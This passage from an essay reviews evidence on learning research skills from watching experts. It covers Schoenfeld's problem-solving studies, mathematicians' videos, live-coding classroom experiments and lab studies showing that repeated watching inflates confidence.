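The same doubt applies to what streamers say about themselves. In *Streaming Software Development*, Kokinda and Rodeghero (2023) interviewed 15 people who stream their programming and who felt that streaming had improved their coding. They may well be right, since they do the work and have to put their reasoning into words, as cognitive apprenticeship asks learners to do. If so, a newcomer might gain more from making a walkthrough than from watching one. But the researchers had invited 103 streamers, and those who agreed to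 talk may have been the ones most pleased with their streaming.

The result was less favorable in a university course described in *Experiences Using Live Streaming as an Informal Learning Tool* (Kokinda, Boyer and Rodeghero, 2025). Students streamed their own software projects every week for a semester, and each watched another streamer for about an hour and wrote a summary. Their confidence in their abilities fell slightly. It seems more likely that working on real projects showed them how much they didn't know than that they became less skilled, but the survey didn't measure skill, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also provides almost no evidence about the effect of watching, which was a tiny part of the course.

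One laboratory experiment did measure how much people learned from streams. *Examining the learning effects of live streaming video game instruction over Twitch* (Payne, Keith and colleagues, 2017) tested 350 participants, varying whether the instructor was an expert or a novice and whether the stream was live or recorded. People taught by novices performed at least as well as people taught by experts. This counts somewhat against the idea that viewers benefit from watching an expert in particular. But a novice may be able to explain the basics of a video game well, and might even remember better than an expert which parts are confusing. A novice researcher who hasn't learned when to distrust a promising plot can't show viewers how to do it. To find out whether expertise matters for research walkthroughs, an experimenter would have to test viewers on decisions that novices usually get wrong.

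## Mathematicians solving problems in front of an audience

Alan Schoenfeld, the mathematics educator whose students brought him problems to solve in class, found that novices usually choose an approach almost at once and stick with it even when it is going nowhere. He based this on more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems. In *Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld (1992) sorts what people do in such a session into six activities (reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying) and plots them against time, so that readers can compare how a student and a mathematician spent the session.

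### Two timelines

One timeline follows two students for twenty minutes. They had to find which three points on a circle form the triangle with the largest area, and justify their answer. They read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it until their time ran out, despite clear signs that it wasn't working. Schoenfeld gives the problem in *Learning to Think Mathematically*, a set of slides from CWSEI, a science education initiative at the University of British Columbia.

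They correctly guessed that the triangle should be equilateral and began calculating its area. When Schoenfeld asked them at the end how knowing the area would help, they couldn't tell him. It wouldn't have helped, because knowing the area of one triangle doesn't prove that all the others are smaller.

A short argument can find the largest triangle inscribed in a circle without any calculation. If two corners stay fixed, the area depends only on how far the third is from the line between them. That distance is greatest when the third corner is halfway along the longer arc, where its two sides are equal. So whenever two sides of a triangle differ, moving the corner between them to that point makes the triangle larger, and only the equilateral triangle can't be enlarged this way. Elsewhere in the slides, Schoenfeld states a rule that these students broke: "Never do anything difficult until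 you have made sure you need to!"

The other timeline follows a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. He spent more than half of his time trying to understand it, and didn't start carrying out a solution until he was sure he was heading the right way. Schoenfeld marks each point where the mathematician commented on his own progress. At one point he said "Hmm. I don't know exactly where to start here", then analysed the problem for two minutes. Later he said he needed only one particular technique to finish, and then used it.

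The mathematician had fewer of the necessary facts and procedures at hand than most of the students Schoenfeld filmed on the same problem, and he came up with plenty of bad ideas. But he dropped the bad ones and solved the problem, while the vast majority of the students did not.

Schoenfeld picked these two sessions to illustrate a contrast, and one mathematician can't represent the profession, though he considers both timelines fairly typical. In roughly 60 per cent of their attempts, the students made a quick decision and never reconsidered it. Because the timelines mostly record what people did, they depend less than narration does on people's ability to explain their own thinking.

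### Teaching students to stop

Schoenfeld designed his college course partly to change this habit, and solving the students' problems in front of them was only one part of the course. For about a third of class time, the students worked on problems in groups of three or four while he walked round the room. He could stop any group at any moment and ask what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help them. By the last question he meant what they would do with a result once they had it, which the pair with the triangle couldn't say.

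At first the students had no answers for him either. He kept asking, so they began to discuss the answers among themselves before he arrived. It took most of a semester, but by the end of the course they did this out of habit.

Schoenfeld describes one pair's session after the course. Their first approach rested on an unfounded assumption, which they noticed after a few minutes, and they tried something else. Their next choice was also bad, and they spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations. Then one of them said they weren't getting anywhere and suggested they "start all over and forget about this". They soon found a solution. Their first two choices were no better than those of untrained students, but they dropped them early enough to try a third.

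After the course, fewer than 20 per cent of attempts followed the old pattern, down from about 60 per cent, and students also solved more problems. Schoenfeld doesn't say how many students or attempts the later figure covers. The earlier figure seems to come from his whole collection, which includes high school students, so the two groups may have differed in age and ability as well as in training. He also taught the course, and students who expected his questions may have been more careful when he filmed them.

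The improvement can't be attributed to watching Schoenfeld solve problems, even if the course caused all of it. His students also practised for weeks while an expert interrupted them, and he attributes the new habit to this coaching. To measure what the demonstrations contributed, he would have needed another class that watched him but never had to answer his questions.

He also reports a study by Frank Lester, Joe Garofalo and Diana Kroll that combined the same methods. In two seventh-grade classes, a teacher demonstrated good habits, monitored pupils' work and led discussions for about 16 hours over 12 weeks. Lester and colleagues concluded that pupils improve only if they regularly attempt many kinds of problem over a long period. They also found that a teacher struggles to demonstrate, monitor and help at once, especially when pupils have trouble with the basic material. A recording could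 take over the demonstrations and leave the teacher free to monitor and help.

### What "try a special case" leaves out

Someone who knows when to abandon an approach also needs to be able to think of another. The mathematician George Pólya listed strategies for doing this in *How to Solve It* (1945), such as working backwards and looking at special cases. Mathematicians recognised that they used these strategies themselves, but for decades researchers had little success in teaching the strategies. Schoenfeld argues that this was because Pólya described them well enough for someone to recognise them in use, but not well enough for someone new to carry them out.

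He shows this with three problems that can all be solved with the strategy "try a special case". Each needs a different kind of special case, and someone who tries the wrong kind can waste a lot of time. The table shows the problems, with the cases he recommends worked out. In the top row, (k + 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k + 1.

| Problem | Special case that helps | What it suggests |
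|---|---|---|
| Add up k/(k + 1)! for every k from 1 to n | Let n be 1, 2 and 3, which gives 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24 | The sum is 1 − 1/(n + 1)! |
| Compare the roots of a polynomial with the roots after reversing the order of its coefficients | Use one that factorises easily: (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2) has roots −1/2, −4 and 2/3, and its reverse has −2, −1/4 and 3/2 | Each root becomes 1 divided by itself |
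| Find where a sequence settles if each term is the average of the two before it | Start with 0 and 1, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and so on | It settles two thirds of the way from the first term to the second |

A mathematician on video might say "let's try a special case." Pólya already gives that advice, so viewers learn more from seeing which case the mathematician picks. They would need to see several problems to tell what makes a case worth trying. Schoenfeld thinks students can learn the more specific strategies, of which there are at least a dozen for special cases alone. This is a reason to build a large collection of recordings and to watch several by the same person on similar problems.

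### Gowers, Tao and Wolfram

Mathematicians took longer than programmers to put unprepared work on video. *Live math video*, a page on the Learning Subwiki, reports that many programmers had filmed themselves at work but that its author could find no mathematicians who had. The nearest substitutes included unprepared lectures and a written log Timothy Gowers published in 2014. The page suggests making live math videos for people who have already been through the material once, so that the mathematician can dwell on the subtle parts.

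Conley's list, *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject*, now includes several mathematicians. Evan Chen, who coaches students for mathematical olympiads, solves competition problems, and a doctoral student who goes by Struggling Grad Student films himself doing mathematics. The best known is Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998 and has several playlists of himself thinking about problems in real time.

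Gowers's six-hour attempt at a geometry problem must include many failed ideas, given its length. Conley's list doesn't record who chose the problem, so a viewer might wonder whether Gowers half remembered a solution. Taking a problem from the audience would remove that doubt.

A video this long could correct a belief that Schoenfeld found among high school students. He asked more than 200 of them how long someone should work on a problem before knowing it is impossible, and their average answer was 11.7 minutes. Few had ever met a problem that needed longer. Watching Gowers spend an hour failing to solve something that looks easy would show them that being stuck is normal. It wouldn't teach them when to change approach. Schoenfeld's college students had the opposite problem and stayed too long with the first thing they tried.

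In *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers (March 2026) complains that much mathematical writing is full of definitions and lemmas that "appear to come out of nowhere" and turn out to be useful only later. This is a problem for people who want to learn how to do research, and for AI systems that train on the literature. He is discussing written proofs, not his videos, and wants them to make the source of each idea clear. A reader could get through such a proof much faster than a six-hour video, but wouldn't necessarily find out what the mathematician tried first.

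Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, records himself formalising proofs, which means translating them into a language that a computer can check line by line. In the first video on his channel, from 2025, he used the proof checker Lean and GitHub Copilot to prove that one particular law forces all the members of a magma to be equal. A magma is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. DataFunTalk's *Tao Zhe Xuan Shows AI‑Assisted 33‑Minute Blind Proof of a Magma Equation* reports that the work took 33 minutes and that the proof had previously filled a page when written by hand.

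Tao seems to have chosen the statement himself, and he knew it was true. In that respect, the video is more like Nanda's replication of his own paper than Nanda's real-time recordings. But Tao still had to decide what to give the AI, what to write himself and what to do when Lean rejected a line. DataFunTalk presents the video as a demonstration of partly automated proving, so it is a poor source for viewers who want to see how Tao discovers mathematics.

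For a later video, Tao used the coding agent Claude Code. In *Terence Tao*, a discussion that helloplanets (2026) started, one viewer praised him for admitting that two earlier recordings had failed, one because the computer crashed and the other because he hadn't shared his screen properly. According to this viewer, Tao had first told the agent to do the whole job at once. It ran for 45 minutes, used up its budget and produced nothing, so he divided the task into steps. This is a useful lesson in delegating to an agent, but if viewers only hear about the failed run, they can't look for an early sign that he should have stopped it.

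Mathematicians can more easily leave their failures visible when they post their work a piece at a time. In the University of Adelaide's *Trying maths live on Twitter* (2019), a mathematics teacher describes posting unfinished thoughts about puzzles other people had set, so followers read each guess before the teacher knew whether it was right. The teacher left the mistakes up and replied to them with corrections, because maths too often looks "slick and easy" when it is really messy and hard.

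The Wolfram Physics Project has published much more than any of these people. Stephen Wolfram and his collaborators are looking for a fundamental theory of physics, and have streamed working sessions since they launched the project in April 2020. On his Twitch page, Wolfram says that science is usually done in private, and invites viewers to ask questions and offer ideas. *Stephen Wolfram Livestreams* lists 93 research sessions, some more than three hours long.

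The Wolfram Physics Project team works on its own questions and often stays with one for weeks. The project's *Livestreams & Video Archive* includes nine sessions called "Metamathematics" from November 2021 to February 2022, along with video logs from the same period, many of which Wolfram made alone. It also has recordings from late 2019, before the project launched, when the team couldn't have known which ideas it would keep. Someone who watched a series of these recordings could see a question change over several months, which a single recording can't show.

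Finding the failures would take patience, though, because the archive lists only each session's date, participants and, for most, a topic. Viewers also have no quick way to tell whether a decision was good, because a theory of physics may take decades to prove right or wrong. By contrast, viewers can see whether Gowers solved his problem, and Tao could check his proof in Lean.

### Experiments on AI

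Schoenfeld's questions apply to AI research almost without change. A researcher about to train a model can ask what they will do with the result. If they would take the same next step whatever the result, they are making the same mistake as Schoenfeld's students, who calculated a triangle's area without knowing how they would use it. A colleague could ask this question on a recorded call, and viewers could pause and try to answer it before the researcher does.

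His timelines would also be easy to adapt. Someone could go through Nanda's nine hours of real-time recordings and mark when he was reading, exploring, coding or checking, with extra categories for debugging and waiting. A beginner could then make the same chart for an afternoon of their own work.

How long to think before starting depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Schoenfeld's mathematician was wise to spend half his time on analysis, since a wrong approach could have used up the rest. Someone preparing a week-long training run has even more reason to think first. But if a plot takes ten seconds, making it is often quicker than working out whether it would be useful. A beginner who copied the mathematician in such cases would work much more slowly than Nanda recommends.

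Researchers running experiments also have less to go on while they work than mathematicians, who can judge each new line and change direction at any time. An experimenter may learn very little until a run has finished, as Tao found when his agent worked for 45 minutes and produced nothing. Recordings tend to skip the wait, but the researcher may be using that time to decide whether to stop the run early. Viewers can learn from that decision only if the researcher looks at the partial results on camera and explains what would make them stop.

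Mistakes are also harder to find in experiments than in mathematics. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, describes how proof checkers let mathematicians break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. No checker can confirm that an experiment measured what the researcher meant it to measure. Nanda's program ran without reporting an error even though its learning-rate code contained a wrong word.

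A failed experiment is usually weaker evidence than a contradiction in a proof. A mathematician who reaches a contradiction knows the assumption behind it is wrong and can discard it. But a training method that works in three runs out of ten will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so a researcher who gives up after three failures will often discard something that works. Deciding when to stop therefore requires a sense of how much results vary from run to run, which watching a mathematician won't teach.

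## Classroom experiments with live coding

Schoenfeld had no class that only watched him solve problems, so he couldn't measure what his demonstrations taught. Computer science teachers have come closer, because they can teach the same course with two kinds of demonstration and compare the results. In live coding, an instructor writes a program in front of the class while explaining it. The usual alternative is to explain a finished program on a slide. Live coding is closer to a research walkthrough than any other teaching method that researchers have tested against an alternative over a whole course.

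Brown and Wilson (2018) recommend live coding in *Ten Quick Tips For Teaching Programming*, partly because they think students who watch a programmer learn more than the instructor consciously intends to teach. Polanyi said something similar about apprentices. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers to program, still called live coding a cornerstone of its teaching in *Live Coding is a Skill* (November 2025). Its learners do more than watch, though, because they type along with the instructor.

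Another argument for live coding is that beginners who see only finished programs may think the programmer wrote them from start to end without a mistake. *Role of Live-coding in Learning Introductory Programming* (Soosai Raj, Patel and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this leads some students to write a whole program before running it, and then to face an overwhelming list of errors. Experienced programmers usually write a few lines, test them and continue, a habit called incremental development. After a 90-minute live-coding session at a college in Chennai, many of the 103 students said in their feedback that it had been useful. But Soosai Raj and colleagues analysed only the comments that mentioned live coding, and those comments could not show whether students programmed differently afterwards.

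### Two ways to teach the same program

Suppose the lesson is about a function that changes the items in a list. In the finished-code version, students see the whole function on a slide. The instructor draws the list as the computer stores it, then writes a table showing how each value changes as the program runs. In the live version, the instructor opens a file, types a few lines and runs them, adding print statements to display the same values. The instructor may also cause an error on purpose, read the message aloud and fix it.

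Both groups therefore hear an expert explain the same program, but only one sees how a programmer might build it. The finished-code lesson is a bit like a paper read-along. These experiments can help show whether watching the work adds anything to a good explanation of the result. They don't test whether a walkthrough is better than reading a paper alone, which is the alternative many newcomers have.

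In the first experiment, reported in *The effectiveness of live-coding to teach introductory programming*, Rubin (2013) taught two groups in a C++ course with live coding and two with finished code. They did about equally well on assignments and exams, but the live-coding groups scored significantly higher on a large final project, where good working habits had the most time to help. Rubin suspected that these students had become better at debugging and testing, but did not measure either. The project score depended partly on how clear a marker found the code, which is harder to judge consistently than an exam answer.

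Amy Shannon and Valerie Summet tried a different design in 2015, in which the same students learned half of each topic from live demonstrations and half from finished code. For example, a student might see one kind of loop written live and another kind already finished. Test scores did not differ significantly between the two methods.

*Live-coding vs Static Code Examples* (Soosai Raj, Gu and colleagues, 2020) compared live coding with showing finished code, using 180 students in a data structures course in India. The live-coding group reported less extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort that goes into coping with a lesson instead of learning from it, such as following a disorganised explanation. Tests before and after the lessons showed no significant difference in how much the groups learned, though the finished-code group improved slightly more. Students may find a demonstration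 easier to follow without learning more from it.

### A record of every run

Exam scores could miss what live coding is supposed to teach, because two students can write the same correct program in very different ways. Anshul Shah and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, therefore collected a copy of each student's program every time the student ran it. They used these copies to calculate two main measures of how students worked.

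The Measure of Incremental Development assesses whether a student added code in manageable pieces and avoided long struggles after each addition. A lower score is better. On beginners' exercises, it matched instructors' judgments 80 to 85 per cent of the time.

The other measure, repeated error density, comes from Brett Becker's *A New Metric to Quantify Repeated Compiler Errors for Novice Programmers* (2016). Making an error once is normal, but repeating it several times in a row is a strong sign that a student is struggling. A student who fixes a syntax error by the next run scores zero for it. Three syntax errors in successive runs score higher than three with successful runs in between.

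Shah, Agarwal and colleagues first compared live coding with showing students finished code in an online course in spring 2022 (*The Impact of a Remote Live-Coding Pedagogy on Student Programming Processes*, 2023). They collected about 150,000 copies of students' programs and found no significant differences in how the two groups worked or in their grades. The average scores for incremental development were 1.75 for live coding and 1.77 for finished code. But nearly all the students had their cameras off, so nobody knew who was watching. Students could also do the assignments with a partner or get help from teaching assistants. Halfway through the term, the instructor had explicitly taught both groups to build programs in small steps and to debug with print statements, which would have reduced any difference between them.

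The team fixed most of these problems in a second experiment that autumn, described in *An Empirical Evaluation of Live Coding in CS1* (Shah, Hogan and colleagues, 2023). The 538 students on an introductory Python course had chosen among three lecture times, and the same instructor taught two of the three groups, one with live coding and the other with finished code. Students didn't know about this difference when they enrolled. The 110 students who agreed to take part from the live-coding group and the 115 from the other had similar school grades and programming experience.

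This time the students wrote programs under supervision, without partners or outside help. They had seven exercises of 10 minutes, one of 15 and one of 40. In one of the short exercises, they had to find the mistake in a program that ran normally but gave the wrong answer.

The table shows the main results. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

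| Measure | Live coding | Finished code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental development, one function (lower is better) | 1.45 | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| Incremental development, two functions (lower is better) | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| Repeated type errors (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.62 |
| Repeated syntax errors (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.98 |
| Repeated name errors (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
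| Print statements added per run | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.96 |
| Found and fixed the mistake | 25.9% | 14.1% | 0.06 |
| Solved the 40-minute exercise | 64.6% | 57.3% | 0.28 |
| Minutes taken by those who solved it | 13.7 | 16.1 | 0.13 |
| Final exam, out of 100 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 0.82 |
| Overall grade, out of 100 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 0.89 |

The print statements are the most direct test of whether students imitated what they saw. The instructor regularly used them in the live-coding lectures, and adding one takes a few seconds, but both groups added only about one for every 15 runs. If students don't copy a habit this visible and easy, it seems optimistic to expect them to absorb an expert's sense of when to abandon an idea, which they can barely see.

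The most encouraging result for live coding comes from the exercise with the hidden mistake, which, like Nanda's learning-rate mistake, produced no error message. Students who had watched live coding were almost twice as likely to find it. But if the eleven comparisons in the table were independent, at least one p-value this low would turn up by chance about half the time. An experiment with several such exercises would be a better test.

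### Noticing a habit without adopting it

Halfway through the term, Shah and colleagues asked the students what they found helpful about the code examples. Those in the live-coding group more often mentioned the instructor's thought process, the steps of writing a program and ways of debugging. They had evidently noticed what live coding was meant to show them, but this made no detectable difference to how they worked. Shah and colleagues suggest that students may need another step, such as coached practice, between seeing a good habit and being able to use it.

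This should affect how much weight we give viewers' comments on research walkthroughs. Garrett Baker noticed that Nanda worked from a theory and that he himself did not. The San Diego students noticed useful things too, and someone who had read only their survey answers might well have concluded that live coding had improved their programming. Instructors can get the same impression. A part-time lecturer told Su and Wang (2025), for *Live Coding in Programming Classes*, that after he made unreadable code readable in class, students wrote more readable code in their next assignments. He may have been right about his own students, but he had no comparison group.

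Eighteen per cent of the live-coding students said the instructor should slow down, compared with 2 per cent of the other group. The live-coding students were also significantly more likely to disagree that lectures held their attention or made it easy to take notes. They had to choose between writing down the code and the reasons for it, and they had no annotated diagrams to copy.

Time is part of the problem. In *Comparing the Experiences of Live Coding versus Static Code Examples* (Watkins, Miller and Settle, 2024), the live session took more than twice as long as the static examples to cover the same material. An instructor with a fixed lecture slot has to hurry or leave something out. Viewers can pause a recording, which may avoid the difficulty with taking notes, but they still spend the extra time. A newcomer could read and reread a paper in the five hours it takes to watch Nanda's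 session on mover heads.

The study closest to a test of recorded walkthroughs followed students through 18 weeks of live-coding videos. Sheng-Rong Tan, Yu-Tzu Lin and Jia-Sin Liou found in 2016 that the students got better at writing programs but not at understanding the concepts. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have improved as much by studying programming for 18 weeks without the videos.

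### Adding practice to the demonstration

Live coding uses only modelling, the part of cognitive apprenticeship in which the expert demonstrates. An obvious way to improve it is to let students try something during the lecture. Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie's ICAP framework predicts that this will help. ICAP is named after four ways of engaging with a lesson, which the framework ranks from least to most effective:

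| Mode | What the learner does | Example with a research walkthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Watches or listens | Playing the video |
| Active | Does something physical with the material | Typing the researcher's code |
| Constructive | Produces something that the lesson didn't supply | Writing down a prediction for the next plot |
| Interactive | Builds on another learner's ideas while contributing their own | Arguing with a friend about what the plot will show |

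In this scheme, what learners do matters more than what the teacher asks them to do. A pair is not interactive if one person talks and the other only listens, and a student who responds to an exercise by copying an earlier example is only active. Riggs's group, who kept pausing Nanda's recording to predict what came next, would count as at least constructive if all five made predictions.

The framework has worked well elsewhere. For example, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues had students in a university physics course spend one week making predictions, solving problems and discussing them. These students scored significantly higher on that week's test than students who had ordinary lectures.

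Shah, Rexin and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Active Live Coding in CS1*, tested whether the same idea works for live coding over a whole term. In autumn 2023, one instructor taught Java to two groups. The 185 students in one group only watched live coding. The 348 in the other also spent five to seven minutes, one to three times per lecture, writing the next part of the program themselves. They discussed their attempts with other students for a few minutes, and then the instructor showed them a solution.

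Observers sat among the students to measure engagement. Each chose ten people and, every 10 to 15 minutes, checked whether they were paying attention or doing something else, such as looking at a phone. In the group with exercises, 61.5 per cent were engaged during live coding before an exercise and 77.7 per cent after it. In the group that only watched, engagement stayed between about 60 and 70 per cent through the middle of the lecture.

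But the students who did the exercises didn't learn detectably more. Shah and colleagues found that, of the questions students got wrong at the start of a lecture, they got 50.7 per cent right at the end with exercises and 53.7 per cent without them (p = 0.06). On two supervised programming tests, the group with exercises scored 4 to 5 points lower, though neither difference was significant. The groups repeated errors at similar rates.

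Two results did reach significance, one favoring exercises and the other favoring only watching. Among students with perfect scores on the second programming test, those who had done exercises built their programs more incrementally, averaging 1.40 compared with 2.08 (lower is more incremental). This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the difference didn't appear among perfect scorers on the first test or among all students on either test. On the final exam, the students who only watched scored higher, 89.0 points to 85.1. But the groups differed in their degree subjects, years of study and programming experience. After Shah and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the gap shrank to about half a point and was no longer significant.

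Exercises take time away from demonstrations, which may be one reason they didn't help. The instructor could spend longer explaining and debugging with the group that only watched, and about 40 per cent of that group named debugging as something useful they saw, compared with about 20 per cent of the group that did exercises. The instructor also had six years' experience of ordinary live coding but had never taught with these exercises. And the instructor sometimes asked both groups to predict what a program would do, so the group that only watched wasn't always passive.

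The San Diego students all wrote programs every week, so ten minutes of practice in a lecture added little to what they were already doing. Someone who watches research videos but does no research might gain much more from the same ten minutes, so predicting the next step of a walkthrough could still be worthwhile. The experiment does show that a lesson can hold people's attention much better without teaching them measurably more. If a group enjoys an afternoon of guessing what Nanda will do next, that is not enough evidence that its members have learned to do it themselves.

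A simpler comparison had a similar result. In *Live coding prompts engagement, but not necessarily grades* (2025), Du, Udokop and Pei compare two consecutive quarters of an introductory course taught by the same instructor, once with live coding and once without it. They report that live coding encouraged students to interact. Students believed it helped them learn, and most wanted to keep it, but assignment scores, exam scores and final grades did not differ significantly between the two quarters.

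### How much this says about research walkthroughs

Live coding in these courses is much closer to a prepared tutorial than to a real-time recording. Instructors who taught advanced topics told Su and Wang that they wrote full solutions before class to make the session less stressful. A few who taught simpler material started class with little or nothing prepared, partly so that students could see how they really thought. One lecturer made deliberate mistakes only in simple programs, because mistakes in complicated ones confused students and he found them hard to handle. In large lectures, the live coding usually lasted five to ten minutes.

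Fear also encourages instructors to prepare. In interviews for *I Feel Like I'm Teaching in a Gladiator Ring* (Berger, Weintrop and Elmqvist, 2025), one instructor called looking up at 200 seats the most terrifying experience he had ever had, and a teaching assistant said his main worry was messing up badly in front of students. Yet the instructors and students interviewed counted mistakes, including unintended ones, among the benefits of live coding. An instructor who prepares enough to feel safe may avoid many of the mistakes that would have shown students how a programmer copes with being wrong.

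Even a completely unprepared instructor would have shown these students few of the decisions that matter in research. Somebody had already chosen the problem, and everyone knew it had a solution that would fit into the lecture. The instructor never had to decide whether to spend an afternoon investigating a strange result or abandon an approach after a week of work. Students didn't have to make such decisions on the tests either. These experiments are therefore fairly good evidence about whether students pick up working habits by watching, but only indirect evidence about research judgment.

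The students' inexperience could also explain some of the results. About half of those in the 2022 classroom experiment had never programmed, and someone still working out what a line of code means may have no attention left for why the instructor wrote that line first. People who watch Nanda's recordings can often program already. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because the students in India had already taken a programming course and didn't learn significantly more from live coding either.

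Watching was a small part of these courses too. Code examples took up about half of the lecture time in the 2022 classroom experiment, and students also had a textbook, weekly assignments, labs and teaching assistants. A newcomer with no mentor gets much less other help, so a good recording could make more difference to them, or less if nobody corrects their first attempts to copy what it shows.

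In the San Diego experiments, students chose their lectures, so the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. In autumn 2022, the finished-code lecture started at 9.30 and the live one at 11. In autumn 2023, when the team tested the added exercises, a compulsory maths course clashed with the earlier lecture, so more maths students took the later one. Soosai Raj and colleagues assigned students at random in their 2020 experiment and also found no significant difference in learning, so self-selection probably isn't hiding a large benefit.

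These results don't rule out a smaller benefit. With about 110 students in each group, the 2022 classroom experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but could easily have missed one half that size. The averages and spreads that Shah and colleagues published are consistent with anything from live coding raising final exam scores by about 4 points to lowering them by almost 6. Their later experiment gives a narrower range for the effect of adding exercises, from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 2, if they adjusted adequately for differences between the groups. For finding the hidden mistake, the plausible effect of live coding ranges from essentially none to 24 more students in every hundred succeeding.

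## Laboratory experiments on learning by watching

Exam scores in the San Diego courses reflected much more than what the students had watched. In a laboratory, psychologists can show people a performance and test them before they have practised. They can also compare how well viewers expect to do with how well they actually do. Most of these experiments use tasks that take seconds or minutes, such as throwing a dart or adding fractions, so applying the results to research always involves some guesswork.

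### Watching and false confidence

In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) asked 500 people how they would choose to learn a new skill. Seventy-two per cent thought that repeatedly watching someone would be the most effective way, compared with 12 per cent for reading instructions. The researchers then ran six experiments, with 2,225 participants in total, to test whether watching makes people overestimate how much they have learned.

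In the first, about 1,000 people imagined having one chance to pull a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who saw a five-second clip of the trick once rated their chances at 3.1, and those who saw it 20 times rated them at 3.9. Other people spent either 5 or 60 seconds with written instructions or just waiting. The extra time made no significant difference to their ratings, so the added confidence came from watching and not simply from having longer to think.

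The next three experiments compared what people predicted with what they could do.

| Task | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalking (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze on a trackpad that reverses movements (0 to 100 per cent) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

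Different people made the predictions and threw the darts, but in the moonwalk and maze game experiments the same people made the predictions and attempted the task. The moonwalkers knew that strangers would rate a video of their attempt. Watching 20 times raised predictions in all three experiments but did not significantly change performance in any. The experiments were too small to rule out some improvement, but the margins of error allow a gain of at most about 5 points at darts, where people expected 9, and 7 points in the maze game, where they expected 11.

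In their last two experiments, Kardas and O'Brien looked for the cause. When they cropped the tablecloth video so that viewers couldn't see the performer, repeated viewing no longer made people feel they had learned significantly more. Viewers apparently need to follow the steps to feel that they could do them. In the final experiment, 145 museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Some of them then held the pins for a minute without juggling, and their average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7. Others read the pins' weight and measurements, or wrote a step-by-step explanation of what the juggler did, and their ratings hardly changed.

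This is a problem for anyone who plans to check what they learned from a walkthrough by summarising it. Summarising may be a better check for a walkthrough than for juggling, because a viewer who can't explain why Nanda made a plot might notice the gap. But a viewer can list everything he did, in order, without being able to choose those steps themselves. The nearest equivalent to holding the juggling pins might be opening an empty notebook with the same data and trying to decide what to type first.

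These clips were also very different from a research walkthrough, since each lasted a few seconds, showed a single success and explained nothing. People who saw the moonwalk only once predicted their ratings fairly accurately. Watching can teach a skill when the video is made to teach it. In *Does an instructional video as a stand-alone tool promote the acquisition* (2024), a randomised trial of practical clinical skills, people who watched an instructional video scored 14.8 points on the first day, compared with 7.7 for people who studied by themselves. A week later the groups swapped, and the people who now watched the video scored 15.9. The dart and moonwalk results therefore show that people can feel they are improving when they aren't, but not that watching is useless. However, the clinical video taught an established procedure, which is easier to convey than how to choose an experiment.

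Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, tested a skill that depends much more on knowledge. They asked 198 people to imagine having to land a small plane because the pilot was incapacitated. Some first watched a silent video of a landing, almost four minutes long, that didn't show what the pilots' hands were doing. A retired airline pilot who had taught other pilots called it "100% useless". Yet those who watched it rated their confidence that they could land without dying at 38 out of 100, compared with 29 for the rest. Both groups rated the expertise involved at about 4.4 out of 5, so people overrated their own ability even though they knew that landing a plane is difficult.

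A second experiment, with 582 people, found a smaller rise, from 29 to 34. The rise appeared only among those who first answered the question about surviving. When people were first asked whether they could land the plane as well as a pilot, the video had no detectable effect on either answer. Jordan and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, viewers of a walkthrough could limit their overconfidence by asking themselves whether they could have run the session as well as the researcher before asking whether they could do something similar.

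Related work at the University of Waikato, where several of Jordan's team are based, found the same kind of mistake with Danish. Context that made some of the language easier to follow also made people more confident that they would understand it in new situations. Similarly, someone watching a walkthrough may follow every step of one investigation and expect to manage the next one alone.

Viewers' confidence also depends on whether they see the performer succeed. Two of Jordan's co-authors helped to run a later experiment in which 237 children and adults watched trick shots with darts, rings and bowling balls. They expected to succeed more often after seeing five successes than after clips that hid the outcome, and less often after seeing five failures. A recording that includes dead ends may therefore give viewers a more realistic idea of the work than a polished tutorial. These experiments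 extend Kardas and O'Brien's result to new tasks and are not exact replications. None gave viewers a reasoning problem to solve afterwards, the kind of task that would best match research.

People who have watched a success many times also become less forgiving of others' failures. In *Clueless Critics*, Wald and O'Brien had people watch an expert draw a hand, look at someone else's poor attempt and decide how much of a ten-cent bonus it deserved. The judges then tried the drawing themselves. Most drew badly, and their criticism softened when they reconsidered. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Wald and O'Brien explain that people criticise failed attempts more harshly because repeated viewing makes a task look easier. A supervisor who has seen many successful investigations but run few might likewise judge a student's failed one too harshly.

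### Watching someone struggle

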